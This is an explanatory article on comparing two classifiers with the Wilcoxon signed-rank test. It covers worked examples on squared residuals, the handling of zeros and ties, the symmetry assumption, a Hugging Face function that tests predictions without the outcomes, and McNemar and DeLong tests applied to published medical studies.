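# Comparing two classifiers with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test on their prediction residuals

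## How the signed-rank test works on paired residuals

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test compares paired measurements. A researcher measures the same subjects under two conditions, takes the difference within each pair, and ranks the differences by absolute size. The researcher then adds up the ranks of the positive and negative differences separately. If neither condition has an advantage, the two totals should be about equal, so a large gap between them is evidence that the conditions differ.

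The chemist Frank Wilcoxon introduced the signed-rank test in *Individual Comparisons by Ranking Methods* (1945). The paper distinguishes unpaired replications of two treatments from paired comparisons, which yield a series of positive and negative differences, and gives a ranking method for each. The method for unpaired data is now called the rank-sum test. According to Urbano (2026), in *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test*, Wilcoxon's aim was to save arithmetic in the years before computers, not to protect against non-normal data, which is the usual reason for choosing the test today.

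Researchers now often use the signed-rank test to argue that one predictive model beats another. Both models predict the same cases, and the test runs on the difference between their prediction errors for each case.

### Classifiers, residuals and the Brier score

A classifier is a model that predicts the probability that each case belongs to a class. In a medical setting the cases are patients, and the class might be "develops diabetes within five years". The outcome y is 1 for a patient who develops the disease and 0 for one who does not.

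The residual for one case is the outcome minus the predicted probability p:

r = y − p

The signed residual is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the predicted probability, so it is positive when the probability was too low and negative when it was too high. The absolute residual is its size without the sign, and the squared residual is its square. If a patient develops the disease after a prediction of .6, the signed residual is .4, the absolute residual is .4 and the squared residual is .16. If the same patient had stayed healthy, the three values would have been −.6, .6 and .36.

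The average squared residual over all cases is the Brier score, named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau (Brier, 1950, *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*). A perfect classifier scores 0, and one that gives every case a probability of .5 scores .25. The signed-rank test can use either absolute or squared residuals, but the choice matters because absolute residuals can reward a model for exaggerating its probabilities.

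The example below uses squared residuals for eight patients. Both models were fully trained beforehand, without data from these patients. The paired difference d is A's squared residual minus B's for the same patient, so a positive d means B did better.

| Patient | Outcome | A's probability | B's probability | A's squared residual | B's squared residual | Paired difference d | Rank of d by size |
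|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | .6 | .8 | .16 | .04 | +.12 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | .4 | .3 | .16 | .09 | +.07 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | .5 | .9 | .25 | .01 | +.24 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 | .2 | .5 | .04 | .25 | −.21 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | .3 | .1 | .09 | .01 | +.08 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | .7 | .5 | .09 | .25 | −.16 | 4 |
| 7 | 0 | .6 | .1 | .36 | .01 | +.35 | 8 |
| 8 | 1 | .4 | .7 | .36 | .09 | +.27 | 7 |

A's Brier score is about .189 and B's is about .094, or about half of A's. B did better on six of the eight patients.

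### Why the pairing matters

Some patients are harder to predict than others, and a hard patient tends to be hard for every model. The variance of the paired difference takes this into account. Write eA and eB for the two models' errors on the same case:

Var(eA − eB) = Var(eA) + Var(eB) − 2Cov(eA, eB)

The last term is the covariance, which is positive when the two errors tend to rise and fall together. If the errors have the same variance and a correlation of .8, the variance of the paired difference is only a fifth of the sum of the first two terms.

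An unpaired test, such as the rank-sum test or a two-sample t-test, treats the two models as if they had predicted unrelated groups of patients, so it has no covariance term. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains that such an analysis counts the variation between easy and hard cases twice. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of language-model evaluation, describes the gain from pairing as a "free" reduction in variance, since it needs no extra data.

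Pairing can change whether a test finds a significant difference. Lecture notes from McGill University, *The Wilcoxon Signed Rank Test (and why we drop the zeros)*, include measurements before and after a treatment. A two-sample t-test on them gives p = .427, while a t-test on the paired differences gives a p-value that prints as .000.

How much pairing helps varies a good deal, though. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) reports measurements for vision models on pictures with and without a disturbance. Under digital corruptions, the paired variance was about a third of the unpaired variance for correctness (right or wrong), and about a fifth for the probability that a model gave to the true class. The second figure is more relevant here, because with two classes that probability is one minus the absolute residual. For correctness in the most extreme condition,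 the ratio approached one, so pairing gained almost nothing. These measurements compare one model under two conditions, but the arithmetic is the same for two models.

The eight patients are an exception to the usual pattern because the covariance between A's and B's residuals is negative, about −.007. A does badly on patients 7 and 8, where B does well, and B does badly on patients 4 and 6, where A does well. The variance of d is about .039, while the two separate variances add up to only .025, so an unpaired analysis would make the comparison look more precise than it is. The reason to use a paired test is that it accounts for the covariance, whether positive or negative, even though this sometimes makes it less sensitive than an unpaired test.

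### The steps of the test

1. Compute the paired difference d = eA − eB for each case.
2. Deal with any differences of exactly zero. Wilcoxon's rule is to drop them and to let n be the number that remain. The example has none, so n = 8.
3. Rank the differences by absolute size, giving rank 1 to the smallest. Tied differences share the average of the ranks they occupy.
4. Add up the ranks of the positive differences to get W+, and those of the negative differences to get W−. The two always sum to n(n + 1)/2, so either one carries all the information.
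5. Find how often a split at least this uneven would occur if the null hypothesis were true. That probability is the p-value.

In the example, B's wins have ranks 3, 1, 6, 2, 8 and 7, so W+ = 27. Its two losses have ranks 5 and 4, so W− = 9. The total is 36, as it should be for n = 8.

The last step assumes that a paired difference of any given size is as likely to favour A as B. Each rank's sign is then like a fair coin toss, so eight ranks have 2⁸ = 256 equally likely sign patterns. The exact one-sided p-value is the proportion of these patterns with a negative sum of 9 or less. One pattern has no negative ranks, one has a negative sum of 1, one has a sum of 2, two have a sum of 3 (rank 3 alone, or ranks 1 and 2 together), and so on up to the seven patterns with a sum of 9. In total, 32 patterns qualify, which gives 32/256 = .125. A two-sided test also counts equally uneven splits in A's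 favour, which doubles the p-value to .25.

A split this uneven would therefore turn up a quarter of the time if the null hypothesis were true, even though B's Brier score is half of A's. Eight patients is a very small sample. With n = 8, the smaller rank sum must be 3 or less for the p-value to fall below .05. If B's two losses had been the two smallest differences, W− would have been 3 and the p-value .039. With five pairs, no result can reach .05, because even if all five differences point the same way, the two-sided p-value is 2/32 = .0625.

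The p-value of .25 is the probability of data at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true. It is not a 25% chance that the models are equally good, a misreading that *Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, 2016) lists among the common errors in comparisons of classifiers. A large p-value also does not show that two models are equivalent.

For larger n, software usually replaces the counting with a normal approximation. Its two constants follow from the coin tosses. Rank i enters W+ with probability one half, so it contributes i/2 to the mean and i²/4 to the variance. Summing over the ranks from 1 to n gives:

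mean of W+ = n(n + 1)/4

variance of W+ = n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/24

For the eight patients, the mean is 18 and the variance is 51, so the standard deviation is about 7.14. The observed W+ of 27 is 9 above the mean, or 1.26 standard deviations, and the normal curve gives a two-sided p-value of .21. Moving W+ half a unit towards the mean, to allow for its whole-number steps, raises the p-value to .23. Both are close to the exact .25, but there is no reason to approximate at this size.

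The normal approximation improves quickly as the number of pairs grows. Wilcoxon's paper gives the height differences for 15 pairs of corn plants, each with one cross-fertilised and one self-fertilised plant. The manual for SciPy, a scientific Python library, uses them as a worked example. Only two differences are negative, with ranks 10 and 14, so the smaller rank sum is 24. The exact p-value is .0413 and the normal approximation is .0409.

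### Zeros and ties

The paired difference on a case is exactly zero when both classifiers give it the same probability. This happens often with coarse models, such as a small decision tree that sorts patients into a few groups, and with probabilities rounded to one or two decimals, both of which also produce ties.

Dropping the zeros is the simplest rule, but it discards cases on which the models agree, and these are evidence for the null hypothesis. The statistician John Pratt pointed out in 1959 that it can also produce a paradox. Take these thirteen differences:

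0, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 14, 15, 17, −18

With the zero dropped, the negative difference has rank 12 out of 12, and the one-sided p-value for a positive effect is .017. Lowering every difference by half a point makes the data less favourable to a positive effect, yet the p-value falls to .013. The former zero becomes a small negative number with rank 1 and raises every other rank by one.

Pratt's remedy is to rank the zeros with the other differences and then leave their ranks out of the sums. The p-value for the original thirteen differences is then .012, and it rises to .013 after the shift, as one would hope.

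Conover (1973), in *On Methods of Handling Ties in the Wilcoxon Signed-Rank Test*, compared the efficiency of the two rules and found situations that favour each. Statistical packages also use different rules. SciPy drops zeros by default, but it also offers Pratt's method and a third that splits the zeros' ranks between the two sides. JMP uses Pratt's adjustment, according to its *Wilcoxon Signed Rank Test* (2020). The same residuals can therefore give different p-values in two programs, so a paper that tests data with many zeros should name its rule.

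Ties change the null distribution because the ranks are no longer the whole numbers from 1 to n. With absolute residuals instead of squared ones, the paired differences for the eight patients are .2, .1, .4, −.3, .2, −.2, .5 and .3. Three of them have size .2 and would occupy ranks 2, 3 and 4, so each gets the average rank, 3. Two have size .3, and each gets rank 5.5. The rank sums are 27.5 for B and 8.5 for A, and counting over all 256 sign patterns with these ranks gives p = .21. In the normal approximation, the mean stays at 18 and the variance drops from 51 to 50.4.

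Tables that assume no ties give the wrong answer here, usually by a small amount. In an example with n = 12 from the University of Minnesota course notes *The Wilcoxon Signed Rank Test*, the table gives .0386 and the exact count gives .0335. Older versions of the standard function in the statistics language R had this problem. The current manual page, R Documentation's *Wilcoxon Rank Sum and Signed Rank Tests*, describes exact p-values that allow for ties.

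Rounding error is a less obvious problem. Computers store most decimal fractions inexactly, so two differences that should tie may differ in the seventeenth decimal place and get different ranks. In one of SciPy's examples, three of the four pairs differ by exactly .05 on paper. The one-sided p-value is .5625 with the raw differences and .5 if they are rounded first. Anyone who runs the test on residuals from rounded probabilities should round the differences before ranking them.

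### What the test assumes, and its null hypothesis

The first assumption is that the pairs are independent of one another, meaning that one patient's paired difference carries no information about another's. Entering two scans of the same person as separate cases breaks this assumption. The two errors within a pair may depend strongly on each other, because the test uses only their difference.

The second is symmetry: paired differences of a given size are equally likely to favour either model. The null hypothesis is that the distribution of the paired difference D is symmetric about zero. In symbols, for every number t,

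P(D > t) = P(D < −t)

Put differently, D and −D have the same distribution. Both R's manual page and SciPy's give the null hypothesis in this form.

Many guides state the null hypothesis more loosely, as in the Handbook of Biological Statistics, where it is that the median difference is zero. In the MedCalc software manual's page *Wilcoxon test (paired samples)*, a small p-value means that the median difference is not zero. This interpretation is correct only if the differences are distributed symmetrically. A median of zero guarantees only that about half the differences are positive. The coin-toss argument also requires the positive differences to be about as large as the negative ones, because otherwise the large ranks will mostly belong to differences of one sign. More formally, symmetry makes the sign of a difference independent of its size, so the null distribution of the rank sum is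 the same whatever the data look like (Ammous, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2022, *The robusTest package*).

Sometimes the design of a study guarantees symmetry. If a researcher tosses a coin to decide which member of each pair gets the treatment, and the treatment does nothing, then swapping the labels within a pair doesn't change the distribution of outcomes. This property is called exchangeability, and it implies that the differences are symmetric about zero. A comparison of two classifiers has no such coin toss, and the two can be equally accurate on average while making different kinds of error.

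Suppose that every patient has a true risk of 15%, that A gives everyone a probability of .2, and that B gives everyone .1. Both models are off by .05, so their expected Brier scores are identical. For a patient who stays healthy, the squared residuals are .04 for A and .01 for B, so d = +.03. For a patient who falls ill, they are .64 and .81, so d = −.17. In a typical hundred patients, 85 differences are small and favour B, while 15 are large and favour A. The mean difference is zero, but the distribution is far from symmetric. I expect this kind of skew whenever the outcome is rare and one model predicts higher risks than the other.

 

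When the differences are asymmetric in this way, the test can reject the null hypothesis almost every time even if the two systems have equal means, and it becomes more likely to do so as the number of cases grows. Urbano shows this for search-engine data.

### The pseudo-median

When the differences are not symmetrically distributed, the test responds to their pseudo-median. R's manual page defines this as the median of (u + v)/2, where u and v are two independent draws from the same distribution. The sample version is the Hodges–Lehmann estimate. To compute it from n differences, one averages every pair, including each difference paired with itself, and takes the median of the resulting n(n + 1)/2 values, called Walsh averages.

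When there are no ties or zeros, W+ equals the number of positive Walsh averages. The eight patients have 36 Walsh averages, 27 positive and 9 negative, matching the two rank sums. If W+ is far from half the total, most Walsh averages, and therefore their median, lie on one side of zero.

For a symmetric distribution, the mean (where it exists), the median and the pseudo-median are equal, but for a skewed one they differ. An exponential distribution with a mean of 1, for example, has a median of .69 and a pseudo-median of .84. In the example with a 15% risk, the mean difference is 0 while the median and the pseudo-median are both .03. The difference between two Brier scores is a mean, so in that case the signed-rank test and the Brier scores lead to different conclusions about the same two models. Treating the pseudo-median as the real target does not help much. Ammous and colleagues point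 out that without symmetry the standard p-value is not correctly calibrated for a hypothesis about the pseudo-median either, because the spread of the rank sum then depends on the shape of the data. They give a corrected version that estimates the spread.

For the eight patients, the mean difference is .095, the median is .10 and the pseudo-median is .095. The corresponding tests also give similar p-values. The paired t-test, which uses the size of each difference, gives p = .22. The signed-rank test gives p = .25, and the sign test, which uses only the count of six wins and two losses, gives p = .29.

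The Walsh averages also give a confidence interval, which is more informative than the p-value. Its endpoints lie the same number of places from each end of the sorted averages. For n = 8, the fourth smallest and fourth largest give a 96.1% confidence interval, provided that the differences are symmetric about their centre. Here the interval for the difference in squared residuals runs from −.07 to .27, which is consistent with B being slightly worse than A, or better by more than A's entire Brier score.

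## A Hugging Face function that compares predictions without the outcomes

A single line of code can run the signed-rank test, but what it tests depends on its input. Hugging Face, a company that hosts machine-learning models and datasets, maintains a free Python library called Evaluate. *Evaluate & Evaluation on the Hub* (Von Werra, Tunstall and colleagues, 2022) presented the library as a way to support best practices in evaluation, including comparisons between models. The library's comparisons include the Wilcoxon signed-rank test.

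The function that Hugging Face (2022) published for the test takes two lists, `predictions1` and `predictions2`, subtracts the second from the first case by case, and passes the differences to SciPy's `wilcoxon` function with the default settings. It has no argument for the outcomes. It returns the smaller rank sum and a two-sided p-value.

The example in the code uses five pairs of arbitrary numbers. Their differences are −1344.12, 133.19, 42, 2.91 and 1.79, so the negative difference has rank 5 and the positive ones have ranks 1 to 4. The function returns a statistic of 5 and a p-value of .625. Swapping the two lists would give the same output, so the output doesn't show which list has the higher values.

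The documentation encourages people to use the function to compare accuracy. Hugging Face's *Types of Evaluations* page recommends its comparison functions as a way to "compare the performance of two or more models" on one test dataset. The *Comparison Card for Wilcoxon*, a short guide to the function, correctly gives the null hypothesis that the differences are symmetric about zero, but its limitations section describes the assumptions as "basically only that the observations are independent". This omits the symmetry assumption, which matters to anyone who wants to conclude that one model's typical value is higher.

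The card also restricts the test to "paired ordinal data", which is odd advice. Ordinal data, such as the grades mild, moderate and severe, have an order but no meaningful distances. The signed-rank test ranks the sizes of the differences, so those sizes must be meaningful, as they are for probabilities.

### Why signed residuals give the same test

It may seem that a researcher could bring the outcomes back in by passing each model's signed residuals, y − p, instead of its probabilities. But both models predict the same case, so the outcome y is the same in both residuals and cancels:

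(y − pA) − (y − pB) = pB − pA

Subtracting the residuals, (y − pA) − (y − pB), gives pB − pA, which is the function's difference, pA − pB, with the opposite sign. The sign change swaps the two rank sums and leaves the two-sided p-value the same. The outcome y cancels whether it is a 0/1 label or a quantity such as a length or a yield.

Squared residuals behave differently:

(y − pA)² − (y − pB)² = (pA − pB)(pA + pB − 2y)

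Here the second factor still contains the outcome. It is positive for a patient who stays healthy and negative for one who falls ill, unless both models predict the outcome perfectly. A higher probability from A therefore counts against A if the patient stays healthy and in its favour if the patient falls ill.

The table shows the function's subtraction for the eight patients from the previous section. The last column shows which model would have done better if every outcome were reversed.

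| Patient | Outcome | pA − pB | Rank by size | Better model | Better model with the outcome reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −.2 | 3 | B | A |
| 2 | 0 | +.1 | 1 | B | A |
| 3 | 1 | −.4 | 7 | B | A |
| 4 | 0 | −.3 | 5.5 | A | B |
| 5 | 0 | +.2 | 3 | B | A |
| 6 | 1 | +.2 | 3 | A | B |
| 7 | 0 | +.5 | 8 | B | A |
| 8 | 1 | −.3 | 5.5 | B | A |

The negative ranks sum to 21 and the positive ranks to 15. Of the 256 sign patterns, 91 have a positive sum of 15 or less, so the two-sided p-value is 182/256, or .71. This gives no hint that B's Brier score is half of A's. (Rounding error can move the function's own result slightly away from this hand count.)

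Reversing every outcome makes A the better model on six of the eight patients, with a Brier score of .364 against B's .569. The rank sums stay at 21 and 15 and the p-value at .71, because the function doesn't use the outcomes. A p-value computed from the predictions alone can't be evidence about which model is more accurate.

### What the test can answer

The function tests whether one model's outputs are systematically higher than the other's. For the eight patients, the average probability is .46 from A and .49 from B, so there is little difference to detect.

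B is better mainly because its probability is higher than A's for three of the four patients who developed diabetes and lower for three of the four who didn't. The improvements in the two groups have opposite signs in pA − pB, so they largely offset each other in the rank sums. A large gain in accuracy can therefore leave the p-value unremarkable, which I think is the main reason the mistake is hard to notice.

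The test can also give a small p-value when neither model is better. In the earlier example with a true risk of 15%, the two models have the same expected Brier score, but A's probability is .1 higher for every patient. Six patients are then enough for a p-value of .03, and with a hundred the p-value is close to zero. The small p-values reflect only that A's probabilities are higher.

This test is useful when the level of the outputs matters. A hospital replacing one risk model with another may want to know whether the new one will predict higher risks for its patients, since that could send more of them for treatment. The hospital can run the test on the day of the change, years before anyone knows who will develop the disease.

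### Passing losses instead of predictions

The fix is to use the outcomes to compute each model's loss on each case, then pass the two lists of losses to the function. With squared residuals, `predictions1` would hold .16, .16, .25 and so on for A, and `predictions2` would hold .04, .09, .01 and so on for B. The function accepts any numbers, despite the names of its arguments. With these losses, it returns a statistic of 9 and a p-value of .25, as in the previous section.

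Some recent studies run the test on absolute errors, so the outcomes affect the result. *Intelligent Virtual Sensor Generation Using KL-Divergence-Based Fusion and Deep Generative Learning* (2026) compares the absolute errors of different models on the same test samples, and *Integrating Meteorological Data for Drought Prediction* (2026) compares those of two models. Environmental measurements taken close together in time often have similar errors, though, so the independence assumption still needs checking.

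For models that output only a class, the same library has a function for McNemar's test, which compares how often each model is right when the other is wrong. This function requires the true labels as an input named `references`.

### Published studies that appear to test predictions

Anyone can make the same mistake in SciPy or another package by giving it two columns of predictions. The clearest published case is *Automated identification of early to mid-stage Parkinson’s disease* (2025), in which five neural networks classified photographs of faces. The study doesn't misdescribe its test, because its methods section lists McNemar's test for accuracy and the Wilcoxon test for differences between the distributions of predicted probabilities.

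Its results show that the two questions can have very different answers. The network ResNet18 classified 99.67% of the test images correctly, and Inception-v4 classified 87.42%. They disagreed on 149 images, and ResNet18 was right on 148 of them. McNemar's test gives p = 5.7 × 10⁻³³, while the Wilcoxon test gives p = .56. Half the images showed patients and half showed healthy people, and Inception-v4 made many errors in both groups, so the differences between the two networks' predictions went in both directions. Across all ten pairs of networks, nine differences were significant under McNemar's test and one under the Wilcoxon test.

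Atilkan, Kirik and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing crayfish sex identification with Kolmogorov-Arnold networks and stacked autoencoders*, describe the Wilcoxon test as a comparison of accuracy, but their formula uses the difference between the two models' predictions for each sample as the quantity to be ranked. They tested several models on body measurements from 112 crayfish, 50 of them male. The best was a Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN), a neural network that learns the shape of its internal functions. It identified the sex of 109 animals correctly, and a conventional neural network identified 91. The published Wilcoxon p-value for these two models is .655.

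The paper's other figures show where that number comes from. When predictions are labels (1 for male, 0 for female), every difference is −1, 0 or 1. The test drops the zeros, and all the remaining differences share the same average rank. If b animals are male only according to the first model and c only according to the second, the normal approximation reduces to:

z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

The numerator of z is the first model's number of "male" labels minus the second's. The published sensitivity and specificity imply that KAN labelled 49 animals male and the conventional network labelled 51. With 20 disagreements, z is −2/√20 = −.447, which gives the published p-value of .655. No other number of disagreements that fits the two accuracies gives that p-value.

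The same calculation reproduces the published p-values for KAN against three other models:

| Model compared with KAN | Animals correct (KAN: 109) | Animals labelled male (KAN: 49) | Published Wilcoxon p | Disagreements where KAN was right | Disagreements where the other model was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional neural network | 91 | 51 | .655 | 19 | 1 |
| Nearest neighbours | 84 | 44 | .336 | 26 | 1 |
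| Random forest | 74 | 42 | .250 | 36 | 1 |
| Naive Bayes | 69 | 33 | .014 | 41 | 1 |

The published tests therefore compared how often the models answered "male". Only naive Bayes differed significantly from KAN, because it labelled far too few animals male. A test of correctness would have strongly favoured KAN in all four comparisons. Even for the conventional network, a split of 19 to 1 gives an exact p-value of about .00004. Atilkan and colleagues also ran McNemar's test, but it has the same problem because they defined it by which model answered "male".

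On features taken from photographs, the mistake produced a significant result instead of hiding one. Nearest neighbours classified 306 of 382 test images correctly and KAN classified 298. The paper reports p = .035, which it takes as evidence that nearest neighbours performed better. But that p-value comes from the difference in how many images each classifier labelled male, 182 for KAN and 162 for nearest neighbours. On the 90 images where they disagreed, nearest neighbours was right 49 times and KAN 41 times, which gives p = .40. The images also came from at most 112 animals, so many of the pairs were not independent.

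The input is less clear when the models predict a quantity. *Deep learning enhanced prediction framework for bio oil yield* (2026) describes the Wilcoxon test as a search for differences in "prediction distributions" and doesn't specify what it paired. The published rank sums and p-values match a test on 245 pairs, the whole dataset, including the 70% of samples used for training. A tuned neural network had about half the root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) of a tuned set of decision trees on both the training and test data. A test on 245 pairs of absolute errors would very probably have detected a gap that large. The published p-value for these two models is .144, so the test probably used predictions or signed errors.

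Ahmad, Al Zubi and colleagues (2026), in *Performance evaluation of machine learning algorithms for predicting liquefaction-induced lateral displacement*, compared AdaBoost, CatBoost and XGBoost models that predict how far the ground moves sideways when an earthquake makes wet soil behave like a liquid. All three combine many decision trees. The paper describes the null hypothesis as a median difference of zero between "paired observations". It doesn't specify whether these were predictions or errors, or whether they came from the 198 training cases, the 49 test cases or both.

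| Models compared | Root-mean-square errors on the test cases (metres) | Published Wilcoxon p |
|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost and CatBoost | .769 and .615 | .011 |
| CatBoost and XGBoost | .615 and .610 | .010 |
| AdaBoost and XGBoost | .769 and .610 | .712 |

The p-values don't match the differences in test error. CatBoost and XGBoost have almost the same error but differ significantly, while AdaBoost and XGBoost have quite different errors and a p-value of .712. This might happen if the test had used predictions, and Ahmad and colleagues interpret the result as CatBoost's predictions diverging from the others. But a test on training errors could also have singled out CatBoost, whose average absolute error on the training cases was the largest of the three (.327, against .204 for AdaBoost and .149 for XGBoost). We can't tell from the published figures whether the test used predictions or training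 errors. Either way, the p-value of .712 doesn't support their conclusion that AdaBoost and XGBoost perform similarly, since a non-significant result is not evidence of equal performance.

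## A diabetes study that tests error rates, ranking and scores side by side

Even when a test uses the outcomes, its result depends on which aspect of the predictions it compares. In *An Optimized and Explainable Machine Learning Framework for Diabetes Prediction*, Nasrin, Asif and colleagues (2026) compared the same classifiers using McNemar's test for error rates, DeLong's test for ranking, and a signed-rank test.

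The data came from Kaggle, a public dataset website, and include about 100,000 records with age, body-mass index, blood glucose, HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar over recent months) and a few other variables. Doctors diagnose diabetes from glucose and HbA1c, so the classifiers identify recorded diabetes rather than forecast it. Nasrin and colleagues set aside 19,230 records for testing, 1,696 of them from people with diabetes.

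The study compared three classifiers. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, a random forest averages many decision trees, and XGBoost adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The paper proposes XGBoost with settings chosen by a search method called the Marine Predators Algorithm.

| Test | Data used | Logistic regression and random forest | Logistic regression and XGBoost | Random forest and XGBoost |
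|---|---|---|---|---|
| McNemar | Right or wrong on each test record | p < .001 | p < .001 | p = .34 |
| DeLong | Ranking of the test records | p < .001 | p < .001 | p = .17 |
| Signed-rank | Ten cross-validation scores per classifier | p = .002 | p = .002 | p = .002 |

Logistic regression does worse than random forest and XGBoost in all three tests. The tests give different results for random forest against XGBoost, even after correcting for the three comparisons within each test.

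Nasrin and colleagues applied the signed-rank test to accuracy scores rather than residuals. They divided the training data into ten parts, or folds, trained each classifier ten times with a different fold left out, and scored it on that fold. XGBoost beat random forest on all ten folds, which gives a p-value of 2/1024, or .002, the smallest two-sided value that ten pairs can produce. This p-value overstates the evidence because the folds share training data. In simulations in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), that overlap raised the false-positive rate to about 19%.

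The abstract nevertheless reports that XGBoost significantly outperformed both other classifiers at p < .001. None of the three p-values for random forest is that small.

The abstract's performance figures for XGBoost don't fit the test set either. They include a precision of 97.7% (the share of positive decisions that are right) and a recall of 95.7% (the share of people with diabetes whom the classifier finds). With 1,696 cases among 19,230 records, these two would imply an accuracy of 99.4%, but the abstract gives 96.7%, which would be correct if half the people had diabetes. The paper's table for the test set gives a recall of 68.3%.

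### McNemar's test

McNemar's test needs only a yes-or-no decision from each classifier on each case. Nasrin and colleagues counted a probability of at least .5 as a "yes". Every record then belongs to one of four groups, and the published accuracies and test statistic together determine how many belong to each:

| | XGBoost right | XGBoost wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Random forest right** | 18,667 | 11 |
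| **Random forest wrong** | 17 | 535 |

Random forest made 552 errors and XGBoost made 546. They shared 535 of these, so the whole comparison rests on the 28 records on which exactly one classifier erred, known as discordant pairs. If the two classifiers have the same error rate, each discordant pair is equally likely to be an error by either one, like a fair coin toss. Write b and c for the two counts, here 17 and 11. The exact two-sided p-value is twice the probability of a count as small as the smaller one:

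p = 2 × Σ C(b + c, k) / 2^(b + c), summing over k from 0 to min(b, c)

C(b + c, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the discordant pairs, and any result above 1 is set to 1. For counts of 17 and 11, p = .345. With 28 discordant pairs, the split would have to be at least as uneven as 20 to 8 for p to be .05 or less.

The chi-squared form approximates this calculation:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

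Under the null hypothesis, the test statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. Here it is 36/28 = 1.29, so p = .26. A common variant, the continuity correction, subtracts 1 from the absolute difference before squaring. This gives 25/28 = .893, the statistic in the paper, and p = .34.

Variants of the McNemar test can lead to different conclusions. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) gives the example of 21 children examined for a lung problem before and after a stem cell transplant. Seven children had the problem only afterwards and one only before. The uncorrected chi-squared test gives p = .034, and the exact test gives p = .070.

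They then calculated false-positive rates at the 5% level for 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The exact test averaged 2.0% and the corrected chi-squared test 1.9%, so both miss real differences more often than necessary. The uncorrected chi-squared test averaged 4.3% and exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but never by more than 0.4 percentage points. Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p test, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the two-sided exact p-value. The mid-p test averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. For random forest and XGBoost, it gives p = .26.

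Software hasn't always followed this advice. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a library for comparing language models that uses the exact test below 25 discordant pairs and the corrected chi-squared test above that. Fagerland and colleagues advise against reporting either test.

McNemar's test is closely related to the signed-rank test. If the error on each case is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, the signed-rank test's normal approximation reduces to the formula from the crayfish study, (b − c)/√(b + c), but counting errors instead of "male" labels. Its square is McNemar's χ². The nonzero differences all have the same size, so they are symmetric about zero exactly when the two error rates are equal, and symmetry is not a separate assumption.

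Among the eight patients of the earlier sections, a threshold of .5 makes A misclassify patients 7 and 8 and B misclassify patient 4. With these three discordant pairs, McNemar's test gives an exact p-value of 1. The signed-rank test on squared residuals gave p = .25. Neither result is significant, but McNemar's test can't give a p-value below .25 with three discordant pairs, and it takes at least six to get below .05.

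Three of the sixteen probabilities in that example are exactly .5. If a "yes" requires a probability above .5 instead of at least .5, A makes three errors and B makes one, and p falls to .625.

### The decision threshold

The diabetes study contains a much larger example of the same sensitivity. Random forest's original probabilities were too high, probably in part because Nasrin and colleagues had added artificial diabetes cases to its training data. They recalibrated the probabilities, adjusting them to match observed frequencies, and kept the threshold at .5.

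| Random forest on the test set | Missed cases | False alarms | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before recalibration | 229 | 1,477 | .911 | .056 |
| After recalibration | 541 | 11 | .971 | .025 |

The McNemar p-value of .34 is for the recalibrated classifiers. Before recalibration, random forest made 1,706 errors and XGBoost made 554, so χ² would have been at least 586 no matter how many errors the two shared. XGBoost would have looked far better than random forest, mostly because a threshold of .5 didn't suit random forest's probabilities.

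The error rate also treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad. Recalibration removed 1,466 false alarms at the cost of 312 more missed cases, or about 4.7 false alarms per missed case. A screening programme that would accept five unnecessary follow-up tests to find one more person with diabetes should prefer the decisions before recalibration, even though they contain three times as many errors. (It could do better still by keeping the recalibrated probabilities and lowering the threshold.)

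In decision theory, the threshold expresses this trade-off. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) explains it with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often recommend advanced surgery when the estimate reaches 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each malignant tumour treated. In general, a threshold t means accepting up to (1 − t)/t false alarms per true case, so a threshold of .5 means accepting up to one.

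At any other threshold, comparing plain error rates can favour the worse model. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX, its accuracy at the 10% threshold fell even though every strictly proper score improved. A strictly proper score has its best expected value only when the model reports the true probabilities.

One remedy is to run McNemar's test separately on people with the disease and people without it. *Diagnostic performance of RIPASA versus modified Alvarado score in acute appendicitis* compares two scoring systems this way. They differed significantly in sensitivity, also called recall (p = .0009), but not in specificity, the share of people without the disease whom a system correctly clears (p = 1). A single test on all errors would have combined the two results.

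### DeLong's test

DeLong's test compares the classifiers' areas under the ROC curve (AUC) and doesn't need a threshold. The AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen person with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, counting ties as half. An AUC of .5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

Four of the eight patients developed diabetes, which makes 16 pairs of one patient who did and one who didn't. A ranks 13 of these pairs correctly and B ranks 15.5, counting ties as half, so their AUCs are .81 and .97.

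To find the standard error of the difference, the test first gives each ill patient the share of healthy patients who rank below them, and each healthy patient the share of ill patients who rank above them. It does this for both classifiers and takes the difference for each patient. If s₁² is the variance of these differences among the m ill patients and s₀² is the variance among the n healthy ones, then:

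SE² = s₁²/m + s₀²/n

The test divides the difference in AUC by its standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution. For the eight patients, the ratio is .156/.196 = .80, which gives p = .43, although the normal approximation is crude with so few patients. In the diabetes study, the AUCs after recalibration were .970 for random forest and .973 for XGBoost.

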